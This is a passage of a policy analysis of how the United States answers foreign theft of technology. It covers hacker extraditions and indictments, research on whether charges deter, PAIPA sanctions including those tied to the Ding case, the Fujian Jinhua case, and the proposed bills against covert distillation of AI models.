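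According to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock, and officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau directed him. In February 2020 he allegedly told one of them that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later, the officer allegedly told him which virologists' mailboxes to open. An AI laboratory would be vulnerable to the same method because researchers discuss unpublished ideas by email.

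Giorgia Meloni's government decided to extradite Xu after an Italian court allowed it (Bloomberg Law, *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking*, 2026). He arrived in Houston in April 2026 and pleaded not guilty. He says the police have the wrong man (Cluley, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*, 2026). In October 2026 the charges against him were still unproven, and his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still free. The State Department was offering $10m for information on Zhang's whereabouts (Greig, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, 2026).

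Other countries' hackers also reached American courts in 2026. Thailand extradited Denis Obrezko, whom prosecutors describe as a former employee of Russia's FSB intelligence agency. He pleaded not guilty to taking part in a spying campaign against Western organisations (Raymond, 2026, *Russian man pleads not guilty in US cyber espionage case*). An Iranian was extradited in a case that closely resembles the 2018 charges against the Mabna Institute, a group of Iranian hackers accused of stealing research from universities (Uko, 2026, *Iranian national extradited to US over alleged $3.4 billion state-backed hacking campaign*). Ahmad Umar Agha, a Syrian hacker, received 42 months in prison after more than a decade on the run (Kovacs, 2026, *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US*).

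None of these men was accused of stealing AI technology, but their cases show that a charge can put the accused at risk for years. Agha's had been public since 2016. A young hacker who expects to travel later in life has to consider that risk.

### Hackers for hire

In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. They included eight employees of i-Soon, a company that hacked for Chinese government customers, and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sold stolen data to that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, and that it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its alleged victims included dissidents, news organisations and Asian foreign ministries. The case did not focus on AI developers. All 12 defendants were at large when the department announced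 the charges.

The Justice Department describes a wider market in which private companies look for vulnerable computers, break into them and search for information to sell. If the Chinese government does not want the information, they sell it to other buyers. To show that the state was behind a particular theft, prosecutors need to trace the payment or the order, as they say they have done in the case of Xu Zewei.

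Charging a contractor's employees might persuade others to refuse such work, and Hinck and Maurer suggest it could also push a government to control its freelancers more tightly. But a ministry that buys from several companies can easily replace one of them. It might even prefer contractors once its own officers have been charged, because it can more plausibly deny ordering a contractor's actions.

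### How often the United States brings charges

Hinck and Maurer collected every public American case from 2014 to 2019 that alleged, or gave them reason to suspect, a foreign state's involvement in hacking or online influence operations. They found 24 cases, with 195 counts against 93 people. China and Iran accounted for seven cases each, Russia for six, Syria for three and North Korea for one. All seven Chinese cases involved economic espionage. Only 6% of the people charged had been arrested.

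That share is a poor measure of the risk to an individual hacker. The risk is close to zero for one who never leaves China, and may be much higher for one who takes holidays in Italy. The share also leaves out anyone named in an indictment that was still sealed.

Machtiger examined the public indictments of state-affiliated hackers up to early 2021, sorting them by who the hackers were, what they wanted, whom they attacked and which crimes prosecutors charged. He gives the total as 14 in one place and 15 in another. He also cites a Council on Foreign Relations database, which lists 155 suspected state operations affecting American targets between 2005 and 2020, 71 of them by China.

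Those figures imply about one indictment for every ten known operations. The real rate since 2014 could be higher, because the database starts nine years before the first of these indictments and some indictments cover several operations. But the database also omits thefts that nobody discovered or reported, which would lower the rate. If one in ten is roughly right, and 6% of those charged are arrested, a participant in any one operation has less than a 1% chance of being arrested for it. This calculation is crude because the two studies define their cases differently, but it suggests that most hackers faced little risk of prison.

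Machtiger argued in 2020 that the United States should stop indicting foreign state hackers, but in a later paper he proposes indicting them more selectively. He reasons that if charges are meant to show other governments which conduct is unacceptable, prosecutors should decide deliberately which combinations of hacker, motive and target warrant them.

### Carlin and his critics

John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division, was largely responsible for the early push to charge state hackers. In a 2016 article that Machtiger summarises, Carlin defends indictments as one part of a response by the whole government. A charge signals to a foreign government that its conduct is unacceptable, while sanctions and diplomacy add pressure. John Demers, who later held the same post, said more bluntly that the department could charge the hackers or watch in silence.

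Carlin's best evidence is from 2014. In *Dawn of the Code War*, written with the journalist Garrett Graff, he argues that Su Bin's arrest greatly affected Chinese thinking, although the American public barely noticed it. Within about a month, the United States had acted openly against two Chinese operations. Hinck and Maurer agree that the charges against the army officers helped bring about the 2015 agreement, and they cite later reporting that Chinese officials took Su's arrest even more seriously. That would fit Nagin's finding that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, since, unlike the five officers, Su was in custody.

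The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams called the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure" in December 2018, days after prosecutors announced the charges over the 12-year campaign. China was still stealing on a large scale after more than four years of indictments. Goldsmith later argued that the charges show how well the United States can identify hackers, but that the lack of serious consequences emboldens those hackers. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, reportedly described the 2014 case as "speaking loudly and carrying a small stick".

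A weak penalty can be worse than none. Hinck and Maurer mention an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A government that expects only an indictment every year or two may similarly come to see indictments as an acceptable consequence of theft.

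Goldsmith and Williams judge the charges by whether the hacking stopped, and by that standard they are right that the charges failed. Hinck and Maurer, who are more sympathetic to the policy, also conclude that charges did not appear to hurt adversaries enough to make them stop, and that the threat of more charges was not enough to make China keep its 2015 promise. Carlin's argument is harder to refute because he never claimed that an indictment would work alone. If hacking falls after charges, an arrest and a threat of sanctions, he can credit the combination, but nobody can tell how much the charges contributed.

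### The case for bare charges

Nguyen's dissertation makes the most developed argument that charges deter without an arrest. She calls such charges "bare" indictments and thinks they work through shame. A public charge labels the hacker a criminal in front of people whose respect he wants, and everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. She extends the idea to governments by analogy with the legal rule that an employer is liable for what its employees do on the job. If China wants other countries to admire its science, an official accusation that its army stole that science damages its prestige.

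To test this, Nguyen adapted an existing dataset of malicious hackers, limited it to bare indictments under the main federal computer-crime law, and inferred the hackers' motives from their behaviour.

In her account, Unit 61398 sought prestige, and Chinese attacks fell steeply around the time of the May 2014 indictment. The Iranians behind the SamSam attacks, whose victims included the city of Atlanta, stopped as soon as their indictment became public. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals money for the government, carried on. She also finds that Chinese hackers later shifted from seeking status to seeking profit, and she takes this as a sign that the charges changed what they considered respectable.

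The weak point is how she assigns motives. She classes the SamSam hackers as thrill-seekers, but Hinck and Maurer list their offence as extortion. If they were mainly after money, they are profit-seekers who stopped, which contradicts her theory. Knowing which hackers stopped may also make it easier for a researcher to see status or thrills in their behaviour. Some of her cases count against a general deterrent effect. Charges did not stop Russian disinformation, and blame from the United States and an international coalition did not deter the Chinese group APT40.

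Even if Nguyen is right about 2014, her theory is less encouraging for AI companies now. An army officer may care about his unit's reputation, but the hacking companies the Justice Department describes work for money. If China has moved more of its hacking to them, charges alone should deter less of it than they once did.

### Fewer thefts or better-hidden ones

Researchers can count only detected thefts. Suppose hackers commit 100 thefts in a year and victims detect 60. Prosecutors then bring charges, and the next year victims detect only 30. The invented figures below show two possible explanations for the drop.

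| Invented case | Thefts | Share detected | Thefts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charges | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Hackers steal less | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Hackers hide better | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The statistics would be identical in the second and third rows, even though the charges would be a great success in the second and would have prevented nothing in the third. Both effects are plausible. An indictment that explains how investigators identified a hacker also shows his colleagues what to avoid, and Hinck and Maurer expect some of them to adopt much stricter security.

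Theft can also move from one agency to another. When researchers reported more Chinese hacking for trade secrets in late 2017 and early 2018, some thought the work had passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security. If so, Unit 61398 could have been deterred even though China was not. The decline around 2015 is also hard to interpret because Mandiant's report, the indictment, Su Bin's arrest and the agreement between the two presidents all came in less than three years.

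Counting indictments does not help much in measuring deterrence, because they appear long after the thefts. One indictment unsealed in 2018 covered hacking from 2011 to 2015. A rise in charges may therefore mean that prosecutors have caught up with old cases.

Forcing hackers to hide helps somewhat by raising the cost of an operation, but this is unlikely to be enough to deter the theft of a frontier model. In the earlier worked example, doubling the thief's $20m cost would reduce his expected net gain only from $480m to $460m. Better concealment would also lower his chance of being punished.

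Contractors' prices might show better than counts of detected attacks whether charges deter hacking or lead hackers to hide it. Contractors who fear charges should demand more money for the same work, even after allowing for the extra cost of hiding it. The i-Soon indictment gives a price range for a hacked email inbox, but a researcher would need comparable prices from before and after a round of charges. Such records usually become public only through a leak or a prosecution, and a trial of Xu Zewei might produce some.

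## Sanctions for stolen trade secrets

The United States can sanction a foreign company without arresting anyone or convincing a jury. Officials decide that the company meets the conditions in a law or presidential order and publish its name, and Americans must then stop any dealings with it that the sanction forbids. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* (2026) points out that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who carried out or benefited from a theft are overseas.

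### What each tool cuts off

The Entity List cuts a company off from American technology. CyberScoop notes that the licence requirement covers re-exports and transfers as well as direct exports, so it can bind a Dutch or Japanese firm that passes on American equipment. The list does not freeze the company's money, and Americans may still buy its products.

By September 2025 the Commerce Department's Entity List covered more than 3,400 parties, according to Kharon. A party can be listed for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, which can include theft but usually involves other conduct. In March 2025 Commerce listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, for developing large AI models and chips to support China's military modernisation, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked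 Tech Firms*, but did not accuse it of stealing the technology.

Blocking sanctions cut a party off from its American property and from dealings with Americans. They usually rest on a 1977 law that gives the president economic powers in a national emergency, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. The owner keeps legal title to a frozen bank account but cannot use it. Because most international dollar payments pass through American banks, a blocked company may also struggle to pay suppliers outside the United States.

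The U.S. Treasury has used blocking sanctions against Chinese hackers. In March 2025 it sanctioned Zhou Shuai, who it said had sold stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. The Justice Department unsealed charges against him the same day, and the State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The Treasury said a "China-backed" hacker had acquired some of the data, but no court has tested that allegation of state support.

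PAIPA, the third tool, is a menu that includes both of the others.

| | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | PAIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it cuts off | Controlled American goods, software and know-how | Property under US jurisdiction and dealings with Americans | At least five of 12 measures, which may include blocking and the Entity List |
| Ground | Acting against US national security or foreign policy interests | The conditions in a presidential order | Significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, or support for it |
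| What Americans may still do | Buy from the company, and sell it uncontrolled goods | Very little without a licence | Import its goods, and whatever the chosen measures leave open |

### Who falls under PAIPA

U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to report to four congressional committees at least once a year. The report must identify foreign persons, meaning individuals or organisations, in four groups:

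- those who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets
- those who gave such theft significant financial, material or technological support, or provided goods or services for it
- organisations that anyone in the first two groups owns or controls, and organisations that act for them
- chief executives and directors of the foreign organisations in the first two groups.

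The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023, when the law took effect. It must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability of the United States. The law applies the word "significant" to the theft, the support and the threat but never defines it, so officials have wide discretion over which thefts count.

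"Knowingly" covers both people who knew and people who should have known. The word appears only in the description of the first group, so the text does not require that someone who supported a theft knew about it.

PAIPA does not require a link to a foreign government for any of the four groups, so it covers a company that steals purely for its own profit. The gap in the evidence that undid Linwei Ding's economic-espionage convictions would therefore not matter here. The government also does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. A sanctioned company can sue, but American courts usually defer to the executive on sanctions.

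PAIPA applies only to foreigners, and it counts permanent residents and anyone physically in the country as United States persons. It therefore cannot be used to sanction Ding while he is in America, although it can be used to sanction his company.

### Five measures out of twelve

For an individual, the president must freeze his property and bar him from the country. For an organisation, the president must choose at least five measures from a list that includes blocking its property, adding it to the Entity List, restricting its banking and currency transactions, stopping Americans from investing in it, and keeping its officers out of the United States.

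The sanctions on the menu vary widely in severity. A president could reach five by refusing a company Export-Import Bank support, opposing development-bank loans to it, limiting large loans from American banks, excluding it from federal contracts and denying visas to its officers. A Chinese AI start-up with Chinese investors and customers might barely be affected. Including an asset freeze among the five would be far more serious. Baliga and colleagues' warning that a mild option can weaken deterrence applies here.

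The president can also waive the sanctions if he finds that a waiver is in the national interest. He must notify the committees within 15 days and give reasons, but he does not have to show that the company has returned anything or changed its behaviour.

The law says the president "shall impose" sanctions, but that duty begins only once he has identified someone, and he decides whether the theft was significant. The first report was due in July 2023, but the first sanctions came more than three years after the law was signed. Foreign companies watching would have learned that the required sanctions could be slow to come. The law expires in January 2030 unless Congress extends it.

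### A Russian broker of hacking tools

The first sanctions under PAIPA followed a theft by an insider. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for Western governments. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight tools and sold them to a Russian broker that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets and was later sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

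The broker, Operation Zero, buys and sells exploits, which are software that takes advantage of security flaws. According to the notice *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026), the tools stolen from the American company were meant for the US government and selected allies, and Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorised user.

On 24 February 2026 the State Department used PAIPA to sanction Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the three as brokers of the stolen secrets. Williams had copied the secrets, so the case shows that "benefited from" can cover brokers who did not do the copying themselves.

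The Russian state's role in the theft is unproved. In a passage quoted by Cryptonewz (2026), the Treasury alleged that Operation Zero had used social media to try to develop "business relationships with foreign intelligence agencies". This suggests that the company was looking for customers, but it is weak evidence that a government ordered the theft.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "If you steal U.S. trade secrets, we will hold you accountable," according to eSecurity Planet's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* (2026). In *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions*, Steptoe expects a broader approach to enforcement because the Justice, Treasury and State departments acted together.

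PAIPA itself seems to have added little to Operation Zero's punishment. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) records that the Treasury also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Matrix and several affiliates under the amended 2015 order on cyber sanctions, which already allowed the government to freeze their property. A Russian broker paying in cryptocurrency probably kept little money in American banks anyway. The sanctions may have hurt Operation Zero more by frightening suppliers, since a researcher outside Russia who sells it an exploit now risks trouble with American banks and authorities.

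### Ding's company and its investor

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used PAIPA for the second time, sanctioning five organisations. It was the first use connected with AI and the first against Chinese companies. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the department's reason for sanctioning each one.

| Organisation | Ground for the sanctions |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, Ding's company | Knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft |
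| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management, known as MiraclePlus | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| MiraclePlus's first yuan fund | MiraclePlus manages it |
| MiraclePlus's second yuan fund | MiraclePlus manages it |
| Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan, a related partnership | The first fund owns it |

The department said that Ding stole the secrets to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies. It did not cite any act by the Chinese government as grounds for the sanctions, so they are not evidence that the government was involved. The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision to acquit Ding of economic espionage, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), but the sanctions do not depend on the result.

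OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out the same five measures for the two funds and the partnership. One freezes all their property under US jurisdiction and prohibits all transactions with them except importing goods. The other four restrict loans above $10m a year, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment in their equity or debt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the asset freeze covers all five organisations.

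American pension funds therefore may not invest in MiraclePlus's yuan funds, American banks may not lend to them or handle their payments, and American companies may not sell them software or advice. The rules also apply to anyone in the United States and to the foreign branches of American companies. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a single count of stealing a trade secret.

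The sanctions on the five are only slightly narrower than ordinary blocking sanctions, even though OFAC put them on its "menu-based" list and not on its better-known list of blocked persons. PAIPA's exception for imported goods could matter to a company that used stolen designs to make chips for American customers, but it makes almost no difference to MiraclePlus, a venture capital fund with no goods to export. Once OFAC has prohibited nearly all transactions, the other four measures have little further effect, but they bring the total to the legal minimum of five.

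The Treasury gave Americans until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three related organisations and certain companies they own, but gave them no such period for Zhisuan. OFAC normally extends a freeze to companies that are at least half owned by blocked parties. MiraclePlus's standard stake is 7%, so most of the start-ups it has backed should be outside the freeze.

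### Whether MiraclePlus invested

In a statement on 20 October, MiraclePlus denied the central fact, that it had invested in Zhisuan. It also said that the US government had not contacted it beforehand and that it was trying to have the sanctions lifted. TMTPost reproduces the statement in *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*.

Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026) presents evidence for and against the claim that MiraclePlus bought a stake in Zhisuan. Chinese company records list Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder since its registration on 17 October 2023. But the file in Ding's criminal case contains an investment agreement between him and MiraclePlus, and the article puts the planned investment at 5.026m yuan, or roughly $700,000. The company records and the agreement could both be accurate if the parties signed the agreement but never completed the share purchase. In that case, the State Department's claim that MiraclePlus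 provided money in exchange for a stake would be wrong or at least incomplete.

The department also relied on the fact that MiraclePlus let Ding present his company to investors, but a slot at an event where dozens of founders speak is little support for a theft. MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's trial and could not answer the evidence there.

The timing also complicates the government's case. Ding made the last of the charged uploads in May 2023, more than five months before Zhisuan existed, so the case against the company has to be that it benefited afterwards. Ding used his knowledge of Google's system to promote Zhisuan, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he had opened the stolen files. Support from MiraclePlus also came after the copying. PAIPA's wording is broad enough for officials to treat later funding as support, but an investor would struggle to know in advance what it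 forbids.

The sanctions will affect the five very differently. Zhisuan was a start-up whose founder had been in American custody or under court supervision, so it had little left to lose. MiraclePlus, a working investment firm, has more to lose. Its dollar funds are not on the list, according to Huxiu, and Chinese start-ups may still accept its yuan. But American investors may leave those funds to be safe, and start-ups with American customers may choose a different backer. China's law against foreign sanctions prohibits organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures, so a Chinese firm that drops MiraclePlus could face legal trouble at home.

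China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without naming any, according to ABC News.

### Fujian Jinhua

Neither use of PAIPA has yet shown what a severe sanction can do to a company. The best example is the older case of Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip company founded in 2016 with money from local government bodies. It was building a plant worth about $5.6bn to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. At the time, China imported nearly all its DRAM, mostly from two South Korean companies and the American company Micron.

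Jinhua was to get its technology from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Micron accused former employees of taking its designs to UMC for UMC and Jinhua to use. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, saying that its new plant, probably using technology of American origin, threatened the survival of American suppliers of memory chips for military systems. Days later, the Justice Department announced charges against Jinhua, UMC and three individuals, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It valued the secrets at up to $8.75bn.

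The listing took effect long before any court heard the evidence. UMC suspended its work for Jinhua, and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the plant. A chip plant needs hundreds of specialised machines, along with spare parts and people to adjust them, and only a few companies make the machines. Jinhua had not begun mass production and had no second supplier for much of this, so its plans stopped within months.

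In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and paid a $60m fine. Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury in San Francisco and acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved their case. UMC's plea establishes that somebody stole secrets from Micron, but not that Jinhua took part or that the Chinese state, which had invested in Jinhua, ordered the theft.

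The acquittal did not restore what Jinhua had lost over more than five years or remove the company from the Entity List. The committee of government departments that decides who is on the list can add a party by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, and a criminal verdict does not bind it.

Jinhua survived in a reduced form. In 2024 Reuters and The Information reported that it had joined a group led by Huawei that hoped to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast DRAM that AI chips need, by 2026. It was still far from the position in the world market that its founders had planned. Meanwhile, CXMT, a Chinese competitor also founded in 2016, built its own DRAM business and became China's largest producer. The Entity List had stopped Jinhua's project but not China's effort to make DRAM.

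Jinhua's acquittal is a problem for deterrence, and if the company was innocent, listing it was also unjust. Chinese chip companies have less reason to avoid theft if they think Washington will list them for being successful and state-funded, whether or not they steal. An AI institute already listed for military reasons also has less reason to avoid theft, because a second listing would do it no further harm.

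### How often sanctions change conduct

Most research on sanctions is about pressing governments to end a war, release prisoners or give up weapons. It applies only indirectly to trade-secret theft, which is covert and often carried out by companies.

The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. They examined 204 episodes since the First World War and scored each on how far the target gave way and how much the sanctions contributed. They counted 34% as at least partly successful. The rate was about half for modest demands, such as freeing a prisoner, and lower for major policy changes.

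The political scientist Robert Pape thought this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. He saw no evidence that the target had conceded in eight, did not count six as economic sanctions, and judged three unclear. The dispute is largely about how much credit sanctions deserve when other pressure is applied at the same time, and the same difficulty affects claims about indictments.

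Imposed sanctions are also a biased sample. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that targets who expect to give way will often do so when threatened, so the sanctions that go ahead are disproportionately against stubborn targets. If he is right, a success rate based on imposed sanctions understates their value as a threat. Measuring that value for PAIPA would require counting the companies that decided against a theft because of the law, which nobody can do.

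*Targeted Sanctions*, edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho (2016), is more useful here because it separates purposes that the older studies combined. It covers United Nations sanctions aimed at particular people, companies or goods, which changed the target's behaviour in about 10% of episodes and limited what the target could do in more than a quarter. The Jinhua case fits the second purpose, because Commerce wanted to stop a plant from opening. It did not ask Jinhua to change its conduct and offered no terms for removing it from the list.

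### Disabling a company and deterring a state

Sanctions that disable a company can be worthwhile even if they deter nobody else. A competitor with stolen designs but no machines to produce them cannot undercut the company it stole from. But the effect depends on what the sanctioned company needs from America and how easily it can find a substitute. Jinhua needed American machines immediately. An AI developer that rents chips abroad or buys American ones might be similarly exposed, but a software company with Chinese customers and Chinese computers would be much less so.

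Sanctions deter the next company only if it believes it will be punished too. If its managers thought there was a 1% chance of losing a $5.6bn plant, the expected cost would be $56m, far less than the $480m that punishment had to outweigh in the earlier hypothetical example. They are unlikely to think the chance is high when PAIPA has been used only twice in nearly four years. Delay also weakens deterrence, and the October sanctions came almost three and a half years after Ding's last charged upload.

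A state can also respond to sanctions by reducing its dependence on American equipment. A government whose chip project fails because it cannot get American machines has a strong reason to fund domestic ones, and China has spent heavily on this. As Chinese suppliers improve, the same listing will do less damage. Until then, the shortage makes stolen designs for these machines more valuable.

Sanctions on investors may work better against thieves who, like Ding, need outside money. After October 2026, a Chinese fund with American investors has a reason to ask such a founder where his designs came from and to reject him if his answer is poor. Cautious funds may also turn away honest engineers returning from American companies. The change would not affect an insider whom an intelligence service pays directly.

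## Penalties threatened over model distillation

The United States used PAIPA twice in 2026, both times after an insider had copied an American company's files. Officials and members of Congress threatened similar penalties against the Chinese companies accused of distilling American models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat in July, the week Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Kratsios had just called legitimate distillation vital to open AI development, so the administration was threatening only companies that distilled models covertly and at scale.

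The phrase "on the table" committed Bessent only to considering a penalty. He did not explain where the line was, who would decide whether a company had crossed it, or whether a company that stopped would escape punishment. Two bills in Congress would settle some of these questions.

### The House bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0.

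The bill covers "closed-source" models, meaning those whose owners keep the weights private and offer access on their own terms. U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

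- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of service that forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

Officials could identify a Chinese laboratory as an attacker without evidence from inside it. They could infer its purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, its use of coordinated accounts, or a match between the requests and the development schedule of its own model. Anthropic gave much the same grounds when it named three laboratories in February.

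If the bill became law, the government would have to act in stages.

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would assess which foreign parties had carried out attacks and which had sold them fraudulent accounts. It would also have to identify any government bodies in China, Russia or other countries of concern that had given them material help.
2. Within 210 days, Commerce would report its findings to Congress, with a classified annex if necessary. It would update the report every year for three years.
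3. Commerce would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.
4. Also within 210 days, the committee that decides who goes on the Entity List would vote on whether to add attackers, account sellers and their majority-owned affiliates.

The president could also freeze the property of any party that the assessment identified, but would not have to.

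The assessment could clarify the Chinese state's role. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI said only that the state was likely aware of the distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* also says an official account of how much each laboratory relies on distillation would be useful. At the time, most of the public evidence came from the American companies that complained of the practice, which made it easier for Beijing to dismiss.

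The Entity List vote applies only to attacks that take place after Commerce completes its first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote due on day 210 would cover only the previous month's attacks. Campaigns from 2025 and 2026 would not require a vote, although the president could still impose blocking sanctions for them.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says the bill would close a loophole in chip export controls, because Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own. This overstates how far distillation can replace chips. A distiller still has to train a model on the answers it collects, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that advanced chips let distillers work on a larger scale.

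### The Senate's BLADE Act

Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act, or BLADE Act, on 5 August with one other Republican and two Democrats. It has nearly the same definitions and assessment as the House bill, but its penalties are mandatory.

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment by Commerce | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
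| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | Officials must vote on parties identified for attacks after the first assessment | Commerce must add every entity it identifies, including for earlier attacks |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| How the president can avoid imposing sanctions | By doing nothing | By certifying to Congress in advance that a waiver is in the national interest, with reasons |

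In the press release *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty says the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), uses "shall" for both. If Congress passed the bill in this form, only its text would be binding.

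Even so, the duty to punish begins only once Commerce has identified an attacker. PAIPA has the same weakness. Commerce would find it harder to delay under the BLADE Act, because it would have a deadline and three government agencies have already named six companies. If it reported finding no attackers, it would contradict those agencies.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Their best chance of passing quickly was as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, to which members of Congress try to attach other proposals because it nearly always passes.

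In June, Huizenga offered his bill as an amendment to the House's defence bill for 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed a separate version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether either version contains H.R. 8283 or the BLADE Act. A provision in one version could still be dropped, because the two chambers would have to agree on a single text.

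In October, some members proposed a gentler approach, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that writes technical standards, would help companies counter distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance would be a form of denial and would not require the government to prove who had attacked whom.

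### Whether distillation steals a trade secret

Bessent's threat covered only distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property, and PAIPA applies only to trade secrets. No court has decided whether a model's answers, or the abilities that a competitor can learn from them, are trade secrets.

A developer can easily show that its weights are secret, because it restricts access to them, but secrecy is harder to show for its model's answers, which it sells. Even if a court accepted that only millions of answers taken together reveal the secret, it would need a way to separate that secret from what ordinary customers learn by using the model.

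Trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret and reverse engineering as a proper one. A distiller could argue that studying how a product behaves is reverse engineering. The developer could reply that the distiller lied to get access. The lie would help show that the method was improper, but the developer would still have to show that the information was secret.

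Both bills avoid this difficulty by defining extraction as a separate wrong. Under either bill, officials could sanction a distiller without deciding whether it had taken a trade secret. IAPS nevertheless considers the lack of a trade-secret finding a gap in the House bill, because it leaves PAIPA's sanctions unavailable. IAPS proposes a clause that would automatically treat identified attackers as having taken part in "activity connected to" significant trade-secret theft.

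With this clause, officials could treat distillation as theft for the purpose of sanctions without showing that any particular answer was secret. They would still have to find that the distillation seriously threatened American security or the economy, as PAIPA requires. The wording may also need work, because "activity connected to" a theft doesn't quite match PAIPA, which covers those who took part in a theft, benefited from it or supported it. Prosecutors would still have to prove in court that the distiller had taken a trade secret, because the clause would not make distillation a crime.

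The amendment is short, but it would add mandatory sanctions to a House bill whose own sanctions are optional, because PAIPA requires sanctions unless the president waives them. It could also expose a distilling company's chief executive and directors to sanctions because of their positions. If Congress wants these results, stating the duty directly, as the BLADE Act does, is clearer than calling distillation theft when no court has done so.

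### Researchers who break the terms

Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, supports H.R. 8283 but worries that it could punish ordinary research. Breaking terms of service can be enough to make someone an attacker under the bill's third condition. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) argues that these terms are private contracts that change often and forbid many things that pose little danger.

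Suppose a university team in Toronto buys answers from an American model under its own name and uses them to train a small research model. If the provider's terms forbid this, the team has carried out a model extraction attack. Canada is not a country of concern, but both bills also cover any other foreign party that carries out such an attack. Neither bill would cover a team at Stanford that did the same thing, because both apply only to foreign parties.

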